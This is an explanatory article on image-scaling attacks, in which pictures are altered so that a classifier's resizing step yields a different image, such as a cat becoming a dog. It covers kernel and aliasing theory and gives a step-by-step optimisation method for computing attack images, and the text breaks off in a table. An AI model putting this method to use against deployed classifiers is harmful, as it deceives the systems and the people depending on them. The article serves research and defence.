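# Image-scaling attacks on image classifiers at test time: how a picture of a cat is classified as a dog

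## The cat-to-dog example and the path from image file to classifier

An image-scaling attack alters a large digital picture so that a person notices little or no change, but the smaller copy that software makes of it shows something else. The usual target is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, because most classifiers work on a shrunken copy of each submitted picture. The attack is a form of test-time evasion, which means it makes a trained model give a wrong answer by changing the input, without changing the model or its training.

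The best-known illustration comes from *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), by Erwin Quiring, David Klein and colleagues at the Technische Universität Braunschweig. It shows a photograph of a cat that the researchers altered, next to the image that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, produces when it shrinks that photograph to a particular size. The smaller image shows a dog, which comes entirely from a small share of the pixels in the cat photograph.

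A person who opens the file sees a full-size photograph of a cat, perhaps with some faint noise. The resizing code treats the photograph as a grid of numbers and computes a smaller grid from it by a fixed rule, regardless of what the picture shows. The classifier receives only the smaller grid, which does not show the cat, so if it answers "dog", it has described its input accurately. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said in a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig that "humans see a different image than the learning process".

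The more familiar way to fool a classifier is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that an attacker computes to exploit the model's decision rule. An image-scaling attack instead exploits the resizing step before the model, and the model may correctly label the resized image it receives.

### From pixels to a label

In the common 8-bit format, a pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. In a greyscale picture, 0 is black and 255 is white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The Stanford course slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) give the example of a photograph with 800×600×3 values, or 1.44 million in total. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528. Shrinking the first picture to the size of the second leaves about a tenth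 as many values, and the resizing method determines how they are calculated from the originals.

A classifier turns those numbers into one score per category. VGG19, the network on which Quiring and colleagues ran their main experiments, has 1,000 categories taken from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The list begins with tench, goldfish and great white shark. The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score s and dividing by the total:

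$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In a worked example with three categories, Li and colleagues start from scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Exponentiating the scores gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a high probability shows only that one category scored higher than the others for this input. It doesn't show whether the input resembles the uploaded file.

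Many classifiers accept pictures of only one size, such as 224×224 pixels for VGG19 and 299×299 for Inception V3. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He et al., 2014) traces this restriction to the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The convolutional layers before them slide small filters across the picture and work at any size, but a larger picture yields a larger grid of results. The fully connected layers have a separate learned weight for each number they receive, so they need exactly as many numbers as they received in training.

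*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists nine popular models, each with a fixed input size, from 32×32 pixels for LeNet-5 to 299×299 for the Inception networks. Systems with their own cameras often resize images too. NVIDIA's self-driving model DAVE-2 takes 200×66 images as input, but the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced images from 320×240 to 1928×1208.

The restriction on input size is partly a convention. *Size Matters* (2021) points out that a fully convolutional classifier can accept pictures of any size if it averages its last grid of results into a list of fixed length. PyTorch's version of VGG19 accepts inputs as small as 32×32, according to the library's *vgg19* page. Developers still resize pictures because a model works best on those prepared the way its training requires. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that the wrong preparation may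 reduce accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a configuration file, stored with each pretrained model, that records the image size and other settings.

Newer systems still resize images. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes between those that process a picture at a resolution that depends on its original size and those that resize every picture to one fixed square. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) write that most deployed pipelines resize images to the size the model expects.

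In the pipeline PyTorch documents for VGG19, software first decodes the file into a grid of pixel values. It resizes the grid to 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, and cuts out the central 224×224. It rescales the values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation for each colour. A red value of 255, for instance, becomes 1.0 and then (1.0 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 2.25. The network computes its 1,000 scores from the result, softmax converts them to probabilities, and the program looks up the name of the winning category.

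Rescaling and normalising act on each value separately and are reversible. Cropping removes a border. Only resizing replaces many pixels with one, and common methods can ignore most of the original pixels because they use only those near regularly spaced points. An attacker therefore needs to know the resizing method and its output size. In the PyTorch recipe, that size is 256, although the network's input size is 224.

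### Four images and two conditions

In their 2019 paper, Xiao and colleagues named the four images in an attack, and Quiring and colleagues adopted the names. Two of the images are large (m×n pixels) and two are small (m′×n′ pixels).

| Symbol | Name | Size | In the cat-to-dog example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | source image | m×n | the original photograph of the cat |
| T | target image | m′×n′ | the small picture of a dog that the attacker wants the classifier to receive |
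| A | attack image | m×n | the altered photograph, which still looks like the cat |
| D | output image | m′×n′ | what the resizing step makes of A and passes on |

The attacker picks S and T, computes A from them, and submits A. The victim's own software then turns A into D, which the attacker hopes will match T. D and T can be identical, but an attack may succeed when they merely resemble each other.

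For the attack to succeed, Quiring and colleagues require two things:

$$A \sim S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{scale}(A) \sim T$$

A has to look like S, the cat photograph, and shrink to something close to T, the dog image. Meeting both conditions with the same picture is difficult, though either is easy alone. An attacker could meet the first by leaving the cat photograph unchanged, or the second by pasting a large dog over the cat, but then anyone who looked at the file would see the dog.

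The sign ∼ is deliberately loose because it stands for a different standard in each comparison. A must look like S to a person, and how close D must be to T depends on the classifier.

### Measuring the two conditions

Researchers usually report a classifier's performance as top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the model's first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the model's five most confident guesses. Top-5 accuracy became standard through the ImageNet competition, where each photograph was labeled for only one object and entrants could return five labels per photograph, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains. On ImageNet, PyTorch lists 72.4% top-1 and 90.9% top-5 accuracy for VGG19, and 77.3% top-1 and 93.5% top-5 accuracy for Inception V3.

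VGG19's first guess is wrong for more than a quarter of ordinary photographs even without an attack, so a wrong label for D would be weak evidence that an attack had worked as intended. Quiring and colleagues instead compared the model's predictions for D and T, and counted the second condition as met if the top five guesses for each image had at least one label in common. This is more lenient than requiring the same first guess. Few matches would occur by chance, since two lists of five labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories would overlap only about 2.5% of the time. However, a D that is only a rough copy of T could still pass.

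For the likeness between A and S they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, a standard measure in image processing. It compares the largest possible pixel value, I_max, with the average squared difference between the two pictures over all N pixels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(A,S) = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\frac{1}{N}\lVert A-S\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

The result is in decibels, and a higher number means a closer match. Quiring and colleagues treat a value above 25 dB as a strong match and a value below 15 dB as a failed attack, so values in between are largely inconclusive. For 8-bit images, 25 dB corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 14 levels out of 255, and 15 dB to about 45.

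PSNR also doesn't depend on where the changes are. Suppose an attacker shifts one pixel value in sixteen by 80 levels. The mean squared error is 80²/16 = 400 and the PSNR is about 22 dB, whether the altered pixels are scattered evenly or packed into one corner in the shape of a dog. A person would react very differently to the two pictures, so the Braunschweig group also showed attack images to 36 people and asked what they could see.

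### Early history

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a December 2017 preprint by Xiao, Li and colleagues, first described the attack, under the name "downscaling attack". The team ran a sample classification program from Caffe, a deep-learning framework popular at the time, with a GoogLeNet model whose input size was 224×224. They gave it two crafted pictures that a person would describe as sheep, and the program classified them as "white wolf" and "lynx cat". Both pictures measured 224×672, so they were shrunk along only one axis, to a third of their original length. The preprint also showed handwritten digits that turned into other digits when downscaled. It offered no automatic way to make such pictures, and the team wrote that they were still developing the tools.

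In the 2019 paper, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, Qixue Xiao and a largely different group of co-authors automated the attack by restating it as an optimisation problem that a computer can solve for a given source and target. They reused the sheep and wolf example against a commercial service, Baidu's image classifier, which labelled a picture of a sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

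It was still unclear why resizing methods with quite different formulas shared the weakness. Quiring and colleagues analysed this using signal processing at the same conference in August 2020, and based defences on their analysis. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) showed that the same trick can also hide poisoned training data. All of these were demonstrations by researchers. When the Braunschweig group presented its defences, Rieck said in the TU Braunschweig press release that nobody had yet reported a real case.

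## Why downscaling reads only some of the pixels

Resizing code computes each pixel of the small picture separately, from pixels in one neighbourhood of the large picture. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) divides this computation into four steps. The code projects the output pixel onto the large picture, which gives a position that often falls between pixels. It then gathers the source pixels around that position, gives each one a weight that depends on its distance, and adds up the weighted values. A source pixel that is never gathered, or only ever given a weight of zero, has no effect on the small picture.

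Most libraries shrink every row first and then every column of what remains, so a single row is enough to explain the method. Suppose a row s has n pixels, numbered from 0, and the code shrinks it to a row d of n′ pixels. The scaling ratio is β = n/n′, so going from 672 pixels to 224 gives β = 3. In the notation of Quiring and colleagues, the value of output pixel p is a weighted sum:

$$d_p = \sum_u w\big(g(p)-u\big)\, s_u$$

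Here g(p) is the position in the source row, and the kernel w is the function that converts a distance into a weight. In a two-dimensional image, a pixel's weight is its horizontal weight multiplied by its vertical weight.

### Positions and kernels

The natural position for an output pixel is the middle of the stretch of source pixels that it replaces. Output pixel 0 replaces the first β source pixels, output pixel 1 the next β, and so on, so the middle of stretch p lies (p + 0.5)β from the left edge of the picture. If the centre of source pixel 0 has the coordinate 0, the left edge is at −0.5, and the position becomes

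$$g(p) = (p+0.5)\,\beta - 0.5$$

OpenCV, a widely used open-source computer vision library, places its sampling points by this formula. Pillow, a popular Python imaging library, measures from the left edge but allows for the half pixel when it computes distances, so its points are the same. The TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined used g(p) = pβ, which starts at the first pixel and shifts the whole grid up and to the left. An advantage of the centred version, which Getreuer (2011) points out in *Linear Methods for Image Interpolation*, is that flipping a picture before resizing it with a symmetric kernel gives the same result as flipping it afterwards.

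The simplest kernel belongs to nearest-neighbour scaling:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } -0.5 \le x < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It is one pixel wide, so the code copies the closest source pixel and ignores the rest. Bilinear scaling uses a triangle:

$$w(x) = \max(0,\; 1-|x|)$$

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of one pixel. This kernel is two pixels wide and covers at most two pixels in a row, or four in a picture. Bicubic scaling uses a smoother curve four pixels wide. Area scaling gives the same weight to everything in the stretch that the output pixel replaces:

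$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1/\beta & \text{if } -\beta/2 \le x < \beta/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When β is a whole number, this is the plain average of a β×β block.

The area kernel widens as the ratio grows. In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues inspected, the other three kernels kept widths of 1, 2 and 4 pixels at every ratio. Those widths make sense for interpolation, which Getreuer describes as finding a function that passes through the known pixel values. Software uses the function to estimate the brightness between those pixels, and the closest pixels are enough for that. Narrow kernels are also faster, because the code fetches and multiplies fewer pixels. But when a picture shrinks, each output pixel stands for a whole region, and the closest pixels may be a small part of it.

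### The share of pixels that count

If the kernel is narrower than the distance between sampling positions, there are gaps between one window and the next, and the pixels in the gaps have no influence on the small picture. A simple count limits how many pixels can matter. A kernel that is σh pixels wide and σv pixels high covers at most σh·σv source pixels. The code places it once for each of the m′·n′ output pixels, so it uses at most m′·n′·σh·σv source pixels. Dividing by the m·n pixels in the large picture gives a bound on r, the share of source pixels used:

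$$r \;\le\; \frac{m'n'\,\sigma_h\sigma_v}{mn} \;=\; \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where βh = n/n′ and βv = m/m′ are the horizontal and vertical scaling ratios. When neighbouring windows overlap, the count includes some pixels more than once and the right-hand side can exceed 1, in which case the bound gives no information.

The victim's software fixes the kernel and the output size, but the attacker chooses how large a picture to submit. With a kernel of fixed width, doubling both sides of the picture divides the bound on the share of pixels read by four, because the attacker still has to control about the same number of pixels out of four times as many.

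In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) measured the effect directly by lighting one pixel at a time in a 100×100 picture, shrinking the picture to 5×5, and recording the brightness of one output pixel. Under bilinear scaling without antialiasing, only four of the 10,000 source pixels affected that output pixel, and each contributed a quarter of its own brightness. At that rate, the 25 output pixels together depend on 100 source pixels, or 1%, which matches the bound for σ = 2 and β = 20. In Lohn's main illustration, a 3744×6660 photograph of a sloth turns into a shark when shrunk to 299×299, and the bound is about 1.4%.

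Quiring and colleagues hid a picture of a cat in a larger picture to show how the share of pixels that count affects what a person sees. With a kernel one pixel wide and β = 4, at most 6.25% of the pixels count, and the cat was invisible in the large picture. At β = 1.3 the large picture was a mixture of both images. At β = 1 the attack had nothing to exploit, because every source pixel is also an output pixel. When they kept β at 4 and widened the kernel to two pixels, at most 25% of the pixels counted, and the cat was already visible. At a width of four, the attack had to alter every pixel. These results come from a single pair of pictures, so they can't establish a general threshold.

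### Counting pixels in OpenCV

Take OpenCV's bilinear method and a classifier that needs 224×224 pixels. If the attacker submits a 672×672 picture, β is 3 and the position formula becomes

$$g(p) = 3(p+0.5)-0.5 = 3p+1$$

The positions are 1, 4, 7 and so on, each exactly on a source pixel. That pixel is at distance 0 and has a weight of 1. Its neighbours are at distance 1, where the triangle reaches 0. With these weights, the method copies every third pixel of every third row instead of averaging neighbouring pixels. The small picture depends on 50,176 of the 451,584 source pixels, or one in nine. The other 401,408 could show a cat, a landscape or random noise without changing the classifier's input.

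With an 896×896 picture, β is 4 and the positions are 1.5, 5.5, 9.5 and so on. Each position is halfway between two pixels, so both get a weight of 0.5. In two dimensions, the code averages the middle four pixels of every 4×4 block, with a weight of 0.25 each, and ignores the other twelve. The documentation of libyuv, Google's library for scaling and converting video frames, describes the same two cases. The library's bilinear filter samples single pixels when the picture is reduced threefold, and mixes pixels 1 and 2 equally in both directions when it is reduced fourfold.

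The same arithmetic gives the following shares for other picture sizes:

| Side of the large picture | β | Bound on r | Share actually used | Weight of each used pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 672 | 3 | 44.4% | 11.1% | 1 |
| 896 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1120 | 5 | 16% | 4% | 1 |
| 1344 | 6 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.25 |

At β = 2, the bilinear method weights every pixel equally and gives the same result as area scaling. As β increases beyond 2, the bound on the share of pixels the method reads falls steadily, but the actual share rises and falls. For example, an attacker who enlarged the picture from 672 to 896 pixels a side would have to control a larger share of its pixels.

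When the ratio is not a whole number, the weights are uneven. A 560×560 picture gives β = 2.5, and the first position is 0.75, so pixel 0 has a weight of 0.25 and pixel 1 has 0.75. In two dimensions, the code reads four pixels for each output pixel, with weights of about 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. It uses 64% of the source pixels, but a quarter of those (16% of the picture) carry more than half the weight in every output pixel. Quiring and colleagues' analysis therefore focuses on how sparse the high-weight pixels are, since an attacker can leave the low-weight ones nearly unchanged.

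### Why some whole-number ratios remove the averaging

The drop to a single pixel at β = 3 and β = 5 isn't specific to the triangle. An interpolating function has to reproduce the pixel values it started from, and Getreuer shows that the kernel must therefore equal 1 at distance 0 and 0 at every other whole-number distance. The bicubic kernel has this property too:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} (\alpha+2)|x|^3-(\alpha+3)|x|^2+1 & \text{if } |x|\le 1 \\ \alpha|x|^3-5\alpha|x|^2+8\alpha|x|-4\alpha & \text{if } 1<|x|<2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

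The constant α is usually set between −1 and −0.5. For any α, the first line gives a weight of (α + 2) − (α + 3) + 1 = 0 at a distance of 1. So when g(p) lands exactly on a source pixel, every other pixel is a whole number of steps away and gets no weight. Bilinear and bicubic scaling then give the same result as nearest-neighbour scaling.

OpenCV's formula can also be written as g(p) = pβ + (β − 1)/2, which is a whole number for every p when β is an odd whole number. The older TensorFlow formula, pβ, gives whole numbers for every whole-number β. Lohn measured four contributing pixels at β = 20, where the older formula would have left only one. This result fits the centred formula that Lohn gives for bilinear scaling.

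The difference is largest for bicubic scaling. At β = 4 in OpenCV, the sampling positions fall halfway between pixels, and the four-pixel kernel reaches all sixteen pixels of each block. With α = −0.5, the two middle pixels in a row have weights of about 0.56 and the two outer ones about −0.06. At β = 5, the same kernel uses one pixel in twenty-five. Quiring and colleagues noted that an attacker who controls the size of the source picture can choose such a ratio and then needs less distortion. Their experiments covered a range of ratios and did not use this advantage. At such a ratio, the choice between these methods also makes no difference to the attacker, because they all return the same small picture.

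Skipped pixels appear to have helped the attack in the first published example, the sheep pictures of 2017. The scaling ratio β was 3 along one axis and 1 along the other. The example used the Caffe framework, which scaled images with OpenCV's bilinear method by default, according to Xiao and colleagues. If the sample program kept that default, one pixel in three determined the whole small picture.

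### A kernel that widens with the ratio

Pillow also offers a method called bilinear, but it uses far more of the picture. The code in Pillow's *Resample.c* multiplies the kernel's width by β when a picture shrinks, and then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The triangle now reaches zero at a distance of β pixels instead of one:

$$w(x) \propto \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)$$

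At β = 4, Pillow's window spans eight pixels along each axis. They lie 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 pixels from the centre on either side, and their weights are 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 32. In two dimensions, 64 source pixels contribute to each output pixel, and the heaviest has a weight of (7/32)² = 49/1024, or about 4.8%, compared with 25% in OpenCV. Near the borders, Pillow cuts the window off and the remaining weights are larger, up to 6.25% in the corners.

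Suppose an attacker wants to make one output pixel 100 levels brighter. With OpenCV's bilinear method at β = 4, raising the four middle pixels of the block by 100 levels is enough. With Pillow's bilinear method, the same change brightens the output pixel by only 19 levels. Turning those four pixels from black to white would add only 49, so the rest has to come from the other 60 pixels in Pillow's 8 × 8 window. Neighboring windows are four pixels apart and overlap, so each source pixel away from the border contributes to four output pixels, and changing it to adjust one of them also alters the other three.

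Stretching the kernel also removes the weakness at whole-number ratios, because the kernel's zeros no longer fall on neighbouring pixels. At β = 3, where OpenCV copies a single pixel, Pillow averages five pixels along each axis, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

### Aliasing

Signal processing has a general explanation for what goes wrong when a kernel is too narrow. The brightness along a row of pixels is a signal, like the air pressure in a sound recording, and can be described as a sum of waves. Broad shapes correspond to slow waves and fine texture to fast ones.

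A row with a fine texture might repeat the values 228, 128, 28 and 128 every four pixels. OpenCV's bilinear method at β = 3 reads pixels 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, whose values are 128, 228, 128, 28 and 128. The small row therefore contains a wave that repeats every four output pixels, or every twelve source pixels, and the original row has no such broad wave. A row that did have one, with its peak at pixel 4, would have produced the same small row, so the two originals cannot be told apart after downscaling. This error is called aliasing, and the false slow wave is an alias of the fast one.

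The Nyquist–Shannon theorem states when samples determine a signal. The sampling rate f_T has to be at least twice the highest frequency f_max in the signal:

$$f_T \ge 2 f_{\max}$$

At β = 3 the code takes one sample every three pixels, so the shortest wave it can represent repeats every six pixels. The texture in the example repeats every four pixels, so the samples can't represent it.

Antialiasing weakens such waves before sampling by averaging over a wider neighbourhood. Shocher explains that shrinking a picture requires a filter that removes frequencies too high for the output, and that the common practice is to approximate this filter by stretching the kernel, as Pillow does. In the example, the false wave swings 100 levels on either side of the middle value. Pillow's weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 reduce that to 11 levels, and a plain average of three pixels, as in area scaling, reduces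 it to 33.

Aliasing also damages ordinary pictures. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu studied it in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) because researchers shrink pictures when they score image generators. They reduced a drawing of a circle by a factor of 8 in several libraries. Pillow, which adapts the width of its kernel to the reduction factor, produced no visible artefacts, while the default settings of OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch left artefacts like those of nearest-neighbour sampling. They also shrank 300 photographs of faces, enlarged them again and compared them with the originals. Kernels of fixed width recovered the originals less accurately, and at a factor of 64 they did little better than nearest-neighbour sampling. The paper mentions image-scaling attacks as the worst case of missing antialiasing.

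### Targeted aliasing

When an ordinary photograph is downscaled, its fine detail produces a false pattern by chance, usually jagged edges or speckle. An attacker who knows the sampling positions can choose the pattern. For example, a 672×672 picture that is black except for white pixels at the positions OpenCV reads at β = 3 has an average value of about 28 out of 255, but the bilinear method shrinks it to solid white. If the attacker gives each of those pixels its own value, the small picture can be anything, including a dog.

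Quiring and colleagues therefore interpret the attack as "targeted aliasing". The attacker alters pixels on a regular grid whose spacing matches the sampling step. This adds a very high-frequency signal that a viewer hardly notices but that the resizing code turns into a picture. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) later used this spacing to detect altered images.

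Xiao and colleagues had already attributed the attack to "data under-sampling" in 2019, and observed that scaling algorithms are designed for natural pictures, not malicious pixel values. The 2020 analysis showed why methods with different formulas fail in the same way. They all place a kernel at regular steps, and the scaling ratio and kernel width together determine how sparse the influential pixels are. Any resizing method is therefore vulnerable if those pixels are sparse enough, including methods that nobody has yet attacked.

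All downscaling loses information, so many different large pictures share the same small copy. Sparsity, meaning that the method reads only some of the pixels, is a narrower problem. Even under area scaling, raising one pixel in a 4×4 block by 40 levels and lowering another by 40 leaves the average unchanged. Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that every downscaler with fixed-point weights, the kind they found in deployed systems, allows changes that cancel out exactly. They also found such changes for Pillow's box filter, which matches area scaling at whole-number ratios. An image-scaling attack, however, has to change the small picture. To raise one of its pixels by 100 levels under nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker has to raise one pixel of the large picture by 100 levels. Under area scaling with 4×4 blocks, the attacker has to add 1,600 levels across sixteen pixels, which means changing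 at least seven of them.

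## How the altered image is computed

An attacker starts with a source image S, a target image T and a known resizing method, and looks for an attack image A that resembles S but shrinks to T. For nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only needs to calculate which pixels the resizing code copies, then replace those pixels in S with the values of T and leave the rest unchanged.

Take one row of nine pixels that shrinks to three. With β = 3 and centred sampling positions, the code copies pixels 1, 4 and 7:

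| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source row | 140 | 142 | 138 | 141 | 145 | 139 | 143 | 140 | 142 |
| Attack row | 140 | 62 | 138 | 141 | 225 | 139 | 143 | 60 | 142 |

The source row is an almost even grey and shrinks to 142, 145 and 140. The attack row shrinks to 62, 225 and 60, a bright pixel between two dark ones. The attacker has changed three pixels by 80 levels each and left the other six unchanged. In a picture that shrinks threefold in both directions, the attacker changes only one pixel in nine.

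In their 2017 preprint, Xiao and colleagues described the method in the opposite order, starting with the target image. When a 4×4 picture shrinks to 2×2, a quarter of its pixels must hold the target's values and the rest can hold anything. They called these free pixels "camouflaging regions" because the attacker fills them with the picture a person is supposed to see.

Lohn applied direct writing to bilinear scaling, which averages up to four source pixels for each output pixel, by writing the target value into all of them. A weighted average of equal numbers is that same number, so the method works whatever the weights are. In the sloth photograph that shrinks to a shark at 299×299, Lohn also placed a boat that appears at 224×224. The two output sizes sample mostly different pixels, but at the few they share, the boat's values overwrote the shark's and left traces of the boat in the shark's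 belly.

### The optimisation problem

Direct writing reproduces T exactly, but a smaller change to S is often enough. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues expressed the search for the smallest change as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Quiring and colleagues, with the pixel range written out, it is

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255$$

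The unknown Δ is a grid of changes, one for each pixel value in S, and the attack image is A = S + Δ. The attack minimises ‖Δ‖₂², the sum of the squared changes. PSNR depends on the same sum, so for a given source the smallest Δ also gives the highest PSNR. Because the changes are squared, one large change adds more to the sum than several small changes with the same total. Changing one pixel by 80 levels adds 6,400, while changing four pixels by 20 levels each adds 1,600.

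The first constraint requires every pixel of the small output image D to be within ε of the corresponding pixel of T, since ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest difference at any single pixel. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the maximum pixel value, or 2.55 levels in an 8-bit picture. Quiring and colleagues started at 1 level and raised ε in steps, up to 50, whenever the solver could not find a solution for a row or column.

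A larger tolerance also reduces the change to the source, because the solver stops once an output pixel is within ε of its target. If the pixel would otherwise have to move 80 levels, a tolerance of 2.55 lowers the squared change by about 6%. A tolerance of 50 lowers it by 86%, but then D may be a poor copy of T.

The second constraint keeps A's pixel values within the range that an image file can store. Without it, the solution might include values such as 270 or −15.

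The solver must keep the scaled-down A close to T, and it makes A look as much like S as that requirement allows. Even the best possible A for a pair of pictures may therefore show the target plainly.

The problem is a quadratic programme, which means that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. The constraints are linear because each output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels with fixed weights. For an output pixel with weights w_u and target value t, the first constraint becomes two linear inequalities:

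$$t-\varepsilon \;\le\; \sum_u w_u\,(s_u+\Delta_u) \;\le\; t+\varepsilon$$

The problem is also convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Standard software can solve such problems reliably or show that no solution exists.

The formula uses only S, T, the resizing weights and ε, so the attacker needs no access to the classifier's parameters, training data or scores. The same attack image can be used against every model that receives its input from the same resizing step. The attacker can also run that step privately and inspect D before submitting anything.

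Xiao and colleagues also define a weaker form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses T but no source image, and makes A differ as much as possible from an enlarged copy of T.

### Splitting the problem into columns and rows

A greyscale picture of 672×672 pixels has 451,584 unknown changes, one for each pixel. According to Xiao and colleagues, the computation needed to solve a quadratic programme grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns, so they looked for a way to divide the problem into smaller ones.

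Two matrix multiplications can represent the libraries' two passes, first over the rows and then over the columns:

$$D = L \cdot A \cdot R$$

The matrix R has n rows and n′ columns, and multiplying A by it shortens every row of the picture from n pixels to n′. The matrix L has m′ rows and m columns and shortens every column from m pixels to m′. Each row of L lists the weights that one output pixel gives to the source pixels in its column. For Pillow's bilinear method and a reduction from 4×4 to 2×2, the matrix is

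$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 3/7 & 3/7 & 1/7 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/7 & 3/7 & 3/7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and R is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged.

An attacker can calculate L and R from a library's source code. Xiao and colleagues also found a shortcut that requires only running the library, not reading its code. They take a picture that is black except for a white diagonal and resize it in only one direction. As a matrix, this picture is 255 times the identity matrix, so the result is 255 times L, apart from rounding. Dividing each row by its sum removes most of the rounding error, because the weights in a row must add up to 1.

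With L and R known, the attacker works backwards through the two passes. The first step is to shrink S horizontally, which gives an intermediate picture S′ = S·R of m×n′ pixels. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to S′ that makes its vertical reduction match T:

$$\min \lVert \Delta' \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert L\,(S'+\Delta') - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The solution, A′ = S′ + Δ′, is a tall, narrow image. The attacker uses it as the target for the horizontal stage and looks for the smallest change to the full-size S that makes A·R match A′.

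In the vertical stage, L acts on each column of the picture separately, so the attacker can solve for one column at a time. In the horizontal stage, the attacker can likewise solve for one row at a time. Shrinking a 672×672 picture to 224×224 involves 224 column problems and 672 row problems, each with 672 unknowns. If the work grew exactly with the square of the number of unknowns, these 896 small problems would take about one five-hundredth of the computation of the single large one. A colour picture needs the calculation three times, once for each colour.

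If ε is zero and no pixel reaches 0 or 255, the two stages together give the same smallest Δ as the undivided problem, although Xiao and colleagues say that the split loses a little precision. If ε is above zero, errors can accumulate. The horizontal stage may miss A′ by up to ε, and the vertical stage may miss T by another ε, so a pixel of D can be up to 2ε from its target even when no weight is negative.

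### The cost of changing one output pixel

How well the attack hides depends on how much the source has to change for each output pixel. Suppose one output pixel has to become brighter by δ levels, and let w be the list of weights that it gives to its source pixels. If x is the list of changes to those source pixels, the attacker needs

$$w \cdot x = \sum_u w_u x_u = \delta$$

Many lists of changes satisfy this equation. One of them is proportional to the weights:

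$$x^* = \frac{\delta\, w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Every other solution equals x* plus some list z with w·z = 0, because the extra changes must cancel out in the small picture. Such a z is at right angles to w, and therefore to x*, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert x^*+z \rVert^2 = \lVert x^* \rVert^2 + \lVert z \rVert^2$$

Adding z can only make the total larger, so x* is the cheapest change. Its squared cost is

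$$\lVert x^* \rVert^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This is the simplest case of a general result, which Stanford University's *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations* proves by the same argument. If W is a matrix of weights with one row per output pixel, and y lists the required changes to those pixels, the smallest solution is x = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹y. The formula for a single pixel is enough when the kernels do not overlap and every value stays between 0 and 255.

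The quantity 1/‖w‖² acts as an effective number of source pixels. It equals k when k pixels share the weight equally, and it is close to 1 when one pixel has most of the weight, however many others the scaling method uses.

The formula also shows that direct writing changes the source pixels more than necessary. In the earlier example of a 560×560 picture, β is 2.5 and each output pixel gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to two source pixels along each axis. To brighten one output pixel in an evenly grey row by 80 levels, Lohn's method raises both source pixels by 80, and the squares of these changes add up to 12,800. The smallest change by this measure raises them by 32 and 96, for a total of 10,240. Over both axes, the total is 36% lower than with Lohn's method.

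### From cost to PSNR

When β is a whole number and the kernels do not overlap, each output pixel has β² source pixels to itself. If every output pixel has to move up or down by δ, the mean squared error of the attack image is δ²/(β²‖w‖²), and

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\delta} + 10\log_{10}\!\left(\beta^2\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term depends on the two pictures and the second on the resizing. For δ = 80, the first term is about 10.1 dB. At β = 4, the common methods compare as follows:

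| Method | Effective number of pixels, 1/‖w‖² | Squared cost per output pixel | PSNR for δ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | δ² | 22.1 dB |
| OpenCV bicubic (α = −0.75) | 1.9 | 1.9δ² | 19.3 dB |
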